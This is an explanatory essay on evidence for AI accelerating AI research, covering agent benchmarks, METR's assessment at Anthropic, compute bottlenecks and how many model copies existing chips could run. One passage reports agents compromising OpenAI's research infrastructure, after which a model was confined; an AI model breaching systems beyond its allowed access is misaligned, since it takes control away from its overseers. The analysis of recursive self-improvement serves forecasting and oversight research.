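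The trend depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Agents have become much quicker at matching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it has grown much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability that improving taste alone would produce a singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this substitution naive, and it extends less than a year of data far into the future.

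### What happens as the budget grows

In 2024, METR and its collaborators released RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks in which people and AI agents worked under the same conditions. Each participant received a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s and a way to score their progress, according to the *AI R&D Evaluation Report*. Agents did better than people when the time budget was short and worse when it was long.

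Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR researchers estimated from interviews with contestants that people need roughly $2,500 worth of labour to make training 1 per cent faster. Agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The two best agents sped up training by only about 1 and 1.5 per cent in total.

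Cunningham and colleagues explain this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent quickly collects the improvements within its reach and then gains little by searching longer. If that holds in general, a company cannot make up for its agents' limits by running more of them. But each curve came from a single run, and newer agents keep finding improvements for longer.

The AI company Prime Intellect has tested agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) and related settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human best of 2,990. People have since cut the record to 2,600. In a later comparison, Prime Intellect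 measured how much of the gap between a 3,290-step baseline and that record each agent closed.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

After one day, Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5, but it doubled its gain over the following week. A one-day test would have missed half of that improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a fixed limit on computation can also systematically understate what agents achieve in tests of other skills. The levelling-off that METR saw may therefore have been a weakness of particular models. Even so, none of these agents matched the human record, and they were working on a problem that people had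 already explored.

Agents do much worse when a task calls for a wider range of ideas. On NanoGPT-Bench, which sets a months-long research task, they recovered only 9.3 per cent of the progress people had made and mostly adjusted numerical settings, according to the link-collecting site Backlist. The agents tested included Autoresearch, a loop published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training program, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats. The loop has sped up training in nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project. The low score is compatible with the high ones at Prime Intellect, because a contest limited to the optimiser and its settings rewards the kind of tuning that agents do most.

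Tuning of this kind is also the least likely to carry over to large models, because the best settings for one model often don't suit another. The maintainer of the speedrun judged that about 70 per cent of the ideas from METR's two best agents were good enough to adopt, but that most would be of little use elsewhere. The clearest example of an idea that moved from small models to large ones is Muon, an optimiser invented by humans, which first appeared in the speedrun and was later used to train large models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Agents have yet to show that they can find ideas in the speedrun that are also useful for frontier models.

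### Randomised trials with programmers

Most AI research still involves people working with AI, and a randomised trial is the natural way to measure how much the AI helps. In the best-known trial, METR (2025) randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI and found that the tools of the time slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes follow-up data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially, but METR also concluded that its method was no longer reliable.

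Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to twenty minutes and leave the others unchanged, AI would save a third of the total time. But if the developer withheld those five tasks, the trial would show no benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed.

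Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. A developer who supervises three agents might take 90 minutes to finish three tasks that would each have taken an hour alone. Each task would take longer from start to finish, but the developer would get twice as much done in the same time.

Even a perfect trial would measure only programming, which is one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial that measures how much a more capable model raises people's productivity. This would help test their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of records of coding agents' work.

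### Varying the compute budget directly

None of these trials shows how much a shortage of chips slows research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, which is similar to what Cunningham and colleagues propose. If researchers with few chips do almost as well as the others, compute is a weak bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also want tests of how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones, and of how much progress comes from better data.

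No company or research group appears to have published such a trial with human researchers. A company would have to deprive some of its teams of chips, and a test at the frontier needs a training run that few organisations can afford. People in the debate therefore rely on guesses. One commenter on the guest article for Epoch AI guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would slow human researchers' progress by a factor of about two, and fully automated research by a factor of 3.5, because the cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers.

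A reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for many examples. That work would help predict when AI can take over research, but not how fast automated researchers could progress with a fixed stock of chips, which the budget trials address.

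AI agents make these trials much cheaper, and *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a step towards one. It gave research agents $500 worth of computing services to improve another AI model's score on a benchmark. The agents could create training data, fine-tune the model and rewrite the software around it. With Claude Opus 5 as the researcher, the model's score rose from 32 to 98 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 18 to 50 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs. Doubling the budget to $1,000 improved results in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark tested.

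Four combinations are too few to show how strongly progress depends on compute. The budget paid for data and testing as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running more experiments. Agents could buy training examples from stronger models, so some of the improvement may have come from copying those models' abilities. Meng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the improved systems are better at research, as they would need to be for the process to be recursive.

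Larger samples exist, but their compute budgets were not controlled. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs, grouped so that every run in a group had the same agent working on the same model. Runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent may keep running longer when its search is already going well.

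A useful trial would also have to change the ratio of researchers to chips by a large factor. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5. Few experiments could detect that difference. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be ten times as fast if the elasticity is 1, and not quite twice as fast if it is 0.5. No company can multiply its human staff by a hundred for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many agents for a few weeks while keeping the compute for their experiments fixed.

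## Measurements inside AI companies

Contests and trials cover small parts of AI research, mostly the parts that are easy to score. Only the companies that build the leading models have records of the whole process: how much computation each model took, how many people worked on it, how heavily they used AI and how good the model was. But the records come from ordinary development, in which nobody holds any input fixed, and the companies decide who sees them. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its records.

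### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

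The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

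The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would fit a different account, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that account much harder to defend.

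Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a list of which methods had worked would be valuable to a rival, but the removal leaves readers with METR's conclusions and little more than one index to check them against. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

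The result surprised people who knew the subject well, which is one reason to take it seriously. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### A doubled slope, or a late catch-up?

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the scores a poor basis for comparing companies.

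In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's scores began rising faster in late 2025 because of reinforcement learning, rather than because AI was doing research. Epoch AI had already found that the best scores on the industry-wide index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. When nostalgebraist separated the scores by company, the 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's scores but not in Anthropic's, whose slope roughly doubled only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with the first acceleration, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

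METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's history suggests that a new training method can double the slope and keep it doubled for some time, so Anthropic's sustained pace is weak evidence that AI is responsible. METR may have a good answer, but the material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

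The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, roughly 1.9 times the older trend of about 15. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the same data quite well. Both fits end in a straight line, which matters more than the exact ratio. On this index, a straight line means that effective compute keeps doubling at a steady rate, so METR has found a single change from one steady pace to a faster one. In an intelligence explosion the slope would keep rising, and one year of scores from a handful of models is too little to tell whether it is doing so.

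Benchmarks may also be losing their value. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Another approach is to count discoveries, which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried for METR in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), using public time series from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A count of discoveries doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions, so it is a useful check on a benchmark index. But the count also rises when more people start looking. Of the three fields, only work on algorithms feeds directly into the next AI model, so a surge of newly found security flaws would be good evidence that models are capable, but not that their successors will arrive sooner.

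### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, and calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

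The obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic began to train its models with far more compute. Growth at the old rate was already part of the earlier pace, so training compute would have had to start growing much faster around October 2025 to explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had data on training compute for each part of the process and is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration.

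Training compute is not the only kind, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

*(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

If labour and compute both triple, progress triples too, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that share gives 44 per cent, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half once the extra research compute is counted.

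METR and Tadepalli are partly answering different questions. If Anthropic bought chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers so productive, then AI in a sense caused the whole increase, and METR's larger share fairly describes what happened. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without those chips, so Tadepalli's share is the better guide to it, provided that research compute grew in step with labour. Tadepalli infers that it did from the company's incentives.

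### How much more do Anthropic's researchers get done?

Anthropic has published several figures on how much AI adds to its researchers' work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

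Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold figure implies for researchers' output. Assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model considered. In the simplest version, coding makes up a third of a researcher's useful work and combines with other work as labour and compute do in Greenblatt's formula, so output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2. If each new line is only half as useful as an old one, the factor drops to about 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues reject the conclusion.

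Asking the staff gives a higher number. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration was the median answer from 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026. Taken literally, it means AI would help the company as much as if every employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains this interpretation and describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

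People also confuse working faster with producing more value. The technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but thought that AI made them three times as fast. METR had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed a risk report in which the company used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research (METR, 2026). METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

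Anthropic's tests of particular skills are more informative about where people are still needed. In one test, each new Claude model is given a program that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. On this task, which has a clear score, Mythos Preview far exceeds human performance.

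Judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. These figures overstate the models' judgement relative to the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

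The company's public and private accounts of the overall effect also differed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but readers would hardly have guessed from it how close the private estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's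 early warning threshold.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that a twofold overall acceleration implies a far larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Capability depends on software and on training compute. If only software progress has sped up, it must have more than doubled its pace for overall progress to double. If software used to supply half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

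Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and combine as in Greenblatt's formula, and compute for experiments grows only as fast as before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Making software progress two to three times faster would therefore take four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the labour gain is now roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, as if every Anthropic researcher had ten days for each day that passed. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their internal models.

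Progress compounds if more capable models speed up researchers further, who then produce more capable models sooner. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

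The forecast depends heavily on whether gains compound. If the pace doubles each time Anthropic's index rises by another 29 points, the next 29 points take a year, the 29 after that take six months and the following 29 take three. At that rate, the index would rise without limit within two years. If the slope stays at 29 points a year, the index would rise 58 points in the same period. Both paths start from METR's estimate. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know whether the slope is still rising, and can't yet tell that from the scores.

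The tenfold figure is also uncertain. In Greenblatt's formula, a threefold speed-up of software needs about 7.4 times the labour if compute for experiments stays on its old trend. If Anthropic has twice as much of that compute as the trend would give it, 4.2 times the labour is enough. The staff's own estimate of twelve times is weak support because it is another informal self-report. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, a good part of the doubling can be explained without extra labour.

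None of this makes rapid progress unlikely. A company that has just made two years' worth of progress in one year could do so again without any compounding.

### If the chips stopped arriving

Everything METR measured happened while Anthropic's stock of chips was growing. Some gains from AI don't need new chips, and the best documented example comes from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

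AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up one of the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made the routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

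An AI had therefore reduced the computing needed to train its own successors, which closed the loop, but the effect was very weak. If all of the recovered capacity had gone into training, the two gains together would have given about 1.7 per cent more training from the same machines. At three months a pass, doubling the output would take 41 passes, or about ten years. To match the threefold yearly rise in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume, a company would need about 64 gains of this size every year. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the loop takes months. Faster training also doesn't automatically make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement. The result dates from 2025, so it is better evidence that such a loop can exist than of how strong one is now.

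Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. Suppose software and training compute each supplied half of its progress before October 2025, and software progress is now three times as fast. Total progress would then be twice as fast as before. If chip deliveries stopped, training compute would stop growing, but software would at first keep improving at its new rate, so total progress would be 1.5 times the old pace. After that, the pace would depend on *r*, without additional experiments to help. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent per index point concerns acceleration without additional compute, so a twofold speed-up while compute is growing does not by itself show that Anthropic has reached it.

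In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, because it is already better at the work, and improving faster, than he had realised. But he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. To explain why, he divides the loop into three links.

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in useful labour, so Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to.
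- **From more labour to more research effort.** Progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of compute, which in his view rules out the strictest bottlenecks. He has changed his mind only slightly about milder ones, which could still appear later.
- **From more effort to better models.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so a given amount of effort seems to achieve a little more than he had thought.

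He adds that people who doubt AI's role should give the third link more credit, since the faster progress must have come from somewhere.

One can test his point about bottlenecks with the constant-elasticity formula. If labour and compute have equal weights, and labour increases twelvefold while the supply of experiments stays fixed, software progress speeds up 1.8 times at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 2.4 times at 0.67, 3.0 times at 0.83 and 3.5 times at 1. Cotra's range of two to three times would exclude 0.5 but could hardly separate 0.67 from 0.83, even though their ceilings on the speedup differ eightfold.

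If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labour, even the case against the lowest elasticity fails. When both inputs triple, research effort triples whatever the elasticity is, because neither input runs short. Davidson's claim that progress doubled without hitting a compute bottleneck would then be true but tell us nothing about the elasticity, since the company would have avoided the bottleneck by buying more chips.

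According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence about what Anthropic is likely to do, since the company expects to keep adding chips, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed compute. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks. With the weights in Greenblatt's formula, lasting acceleration on a fixed stock of chips requires an *r* above about 1.8. Of the published central estimates, only Ho and Whitfill's for language models is that high. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting the compute companies use for research through regulation.

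## How many copies of a model existing computers could run

A model that can do research won't speed up research much unless its developer can run many copies of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if software is the last part of advanced AI to be developed, there may already be enough computers to run a great many fast copies as soon as the software is ready. He called this a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relied on the same idea.

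The current version of the premise is about the developer's own chips. Eth and Davidson, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, argue that a company that can train a leading model can then run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second.

The computers used to train a model could run many copies of it because training takes so much computation. Models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, and training on a token takes roughly three times as many operations as generating one later. Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. Over the next 90 days, the same chips, performing the same number of operations, could generate 90 trillion tokens, or a trillion a day. That is enough for about 230,000 copies generating 50 tokens a second around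 the clock. The model's size doesn't affect this estimate, because a bigger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

### From chips to copies

A direct calculation starts from the hardware:

*copies = (chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed in use) / (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)*

Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each weight that the model uses for that token. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters therefore needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and a copy writing 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ operations a second. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 chips of that speed, running at 30 per cent of their peak, supply 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That is enough to run 3 million copies at once, or 30 per chip.

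This figure leaves out memory. The chips store a record of what each copy has read and written, and they have to read that record and the model's weights to produce each new token. Suppose eight H100s with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory share one set of weights, which takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The calculation above puts 240 copies on these chips, but if each copy's record takes 10 gigabytes, only 54 fit. The chips can also read only about 27 terabytes a second in total, which is enough to run 43 copies at 50 tokens a second. At 43 copies per eight chips, all 100,000 chips could run about 540,000 copies instead of 3 million.

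The 10 gigabytes is an assumption, and the real figure varies with the model and the length of the task. But SemiAnalysis confirms that long agent sessions strain the chips' fast memory, and operators respond by moving part of the record to slower memory. Epoch AI allows for such limits by assuming that chips generating text run at 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. Eight chips running 43 copies operate at about 5 per cent of peak speed, so reducing the total for both memory and low utilisation would count the same limit twice. Newer hardware is easing the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

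How much work a copy can do depends on how many tokens it uses to reason. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. A copy writing 50 tokens a second without a break produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so it might do the work of anywhere from half a person to five people. The table applies this range to the 100,000 chips. Its last two rows use 300 billion active parameters, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.

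| Assumptions | Copies | Human workdays of output per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ active parameters, 30% of peak speed | 3 million | 1.6–16 million |
| 10¹¹ active parameters, 5% of peak speed | 500,000 | 270,000–2.7 million |
| 3 × 10¹¹ active parameters, 30% of peak speed | 1 million | 540,000–5.4 million |
| 3 × 10¹¹ active parameters, 5% of peak speed | 167,000 | 90,000–900,000 |

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that it thought OpenAI was using to run models. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, combining an estimate based on this hardware with one based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends. Its median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of that range reflects uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day's work. Counting one token of GPT-5's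 output as one token of human thought gives 80 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, estimated that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million AI workers. It assumed that each worker had a 40-hour week and that cloud services kept half their capacity free for busy periods. Both assumptions suit office work for customers better than research inside an AI company, where agents can work through the night and use chips that customers leave idle.

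Even the lowest figure in the table, 90,000, is nine times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted across all the frontier AI companies, so on numbers alone the premise still holds after these corrections. It also requires a model that can do the work and a company willing to give that model the chips.

### Who else needs the chips

AI companies already have uses for nearly all of their hardware, whereas Bostrom's overhang suggests hardware standing idle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it used about half of its computing that year to serve users and about half for research and development. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025.

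Most of the research half goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
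| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went to testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because about 40 per cent of its training cost comes from a rough estimate for a video model. The figures measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug code or wait between runs, so final training runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

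If OpenAI still spent a tenth of its research computing on final training runs in 2025, those runs took up only about 5 per cent of all the computing it used. The company could then run far more copies than the computing used for those runs alone would suggest. But the copies would need much of the remaining research computing for their own experiments.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, shows how a company might divide its compute. In the forecast, the leading company uses only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers at the end of 2027, and 35 per cent for their experiments. About 6 per cent is enough to run a million copies that think 50 times as fast as a person, mostly on chips built for running models. The forecast assumes very rapid progress beforehand, so it is better evidence about how to divide chips sensibly than about what will happen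 in 2027.

Six per cent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is about 100,000, the number in the worked example. Another 35 per cent would give the copies about 610,000 chips for experiments. If there were 3 million copies, about five would have to share each chip, whereas a human research staff of 10,000 would have 61 chips each. The company could therefore run the copies quite easily, but it could not give each one nearly as much computing power for experiments as a human researcher has now.

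An AI company gives up revenue when it takes chips away from serving customers. In the Invest Like the Best podcast episode *Krishna Rao* (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described how the company allocates its compute. According to a transcript, sozai.app's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic divides its compute among developing models, speeding up its own staff and serving customers. It keeps a minimum for model development even when that makes customers harder to serve. Teams argue for more compute by explaining what they would do with it, and the company can move chips between uses at fairly short notice. Rao said that the compute set aside for employees to use the models could bring in billions of dollars of revenue.

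Anthropic has therefore already accepted a large cost to run copies internally. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the company also saves capacity by scheduling training around customers' busiest hours. But diverting chips may become more expensive, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

### Putting the copies to work on AI research

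Managers must decide to use a capable model and the available chips as a research workforce. This means releasing the model inside the company, giving it access to the code and computing clusters, and setting a budget for running it and for experiments. The company may refuse any of these for reasons of safety, security or cost.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how much an AI company uses agents in its own research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher's daily agent use came to more than $600 at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth's to more than $7,000.

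That is far below what the hardware allows. Even if OpenAI's research organisation had 10,000 people, 3.1 agents each would make 31,000 agents, less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's 7 million. The comparison is loose because OpenAI counts hours of running time and Epoch AI counts finished work, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain it. A shortage of chips for running models can hardly have been the main limit on the number of agents in mid-2026.

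Human supervision is a more likely limit. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and agents spend very few of their tokens on high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. If half of such tasks each needed 15 minutes of a person's time, one person working full time could supervise 64 tasks a day. Ten thousand people could supervise 640,000, leaving most of 3 million copies without help.

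The gap may close quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. Willison (2026) guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, internal release alone can change the amount of AI labour within weeks, before the public has the model. Rao said Anthropic's staff also sometimes work with unreleased models.

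A company can also withdraw access. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. On 7 August it confined Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

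The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by another 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the difference, so total use hardly changed. The episode shows that managers sometimes keep a capable model away from research. It also shows that restricting one model may do little to slow a company down, because its researchers soon use the chips for other work.

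Outsiders can't see the budgets behind these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns about recursive self-improvement is how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running models. OpenAI's figures cover the use of agents but not their share of the company's total compute.

### More copies or better ones

None of these counts measures how capable the copies are or accounts for copies duplicating each other's work. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current AI systems can't do with any amount of computation.

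*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the point with a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who analysed the position and voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options to them. Research is easier to divide among many workers than a chess game is, so numbers should matter more in research. The comparison applies best to decisions a group must make together, such as which design to use for the next large training run.

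A company can use extra computing power to run more copies of a model, let each copy reason for longer, or run a larger and more capable model. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year if companies used all their gains to run more copies, because models of a fixed ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. A more recent estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is that the cost of a given level of performance falls faster, by about 13-fold a year.

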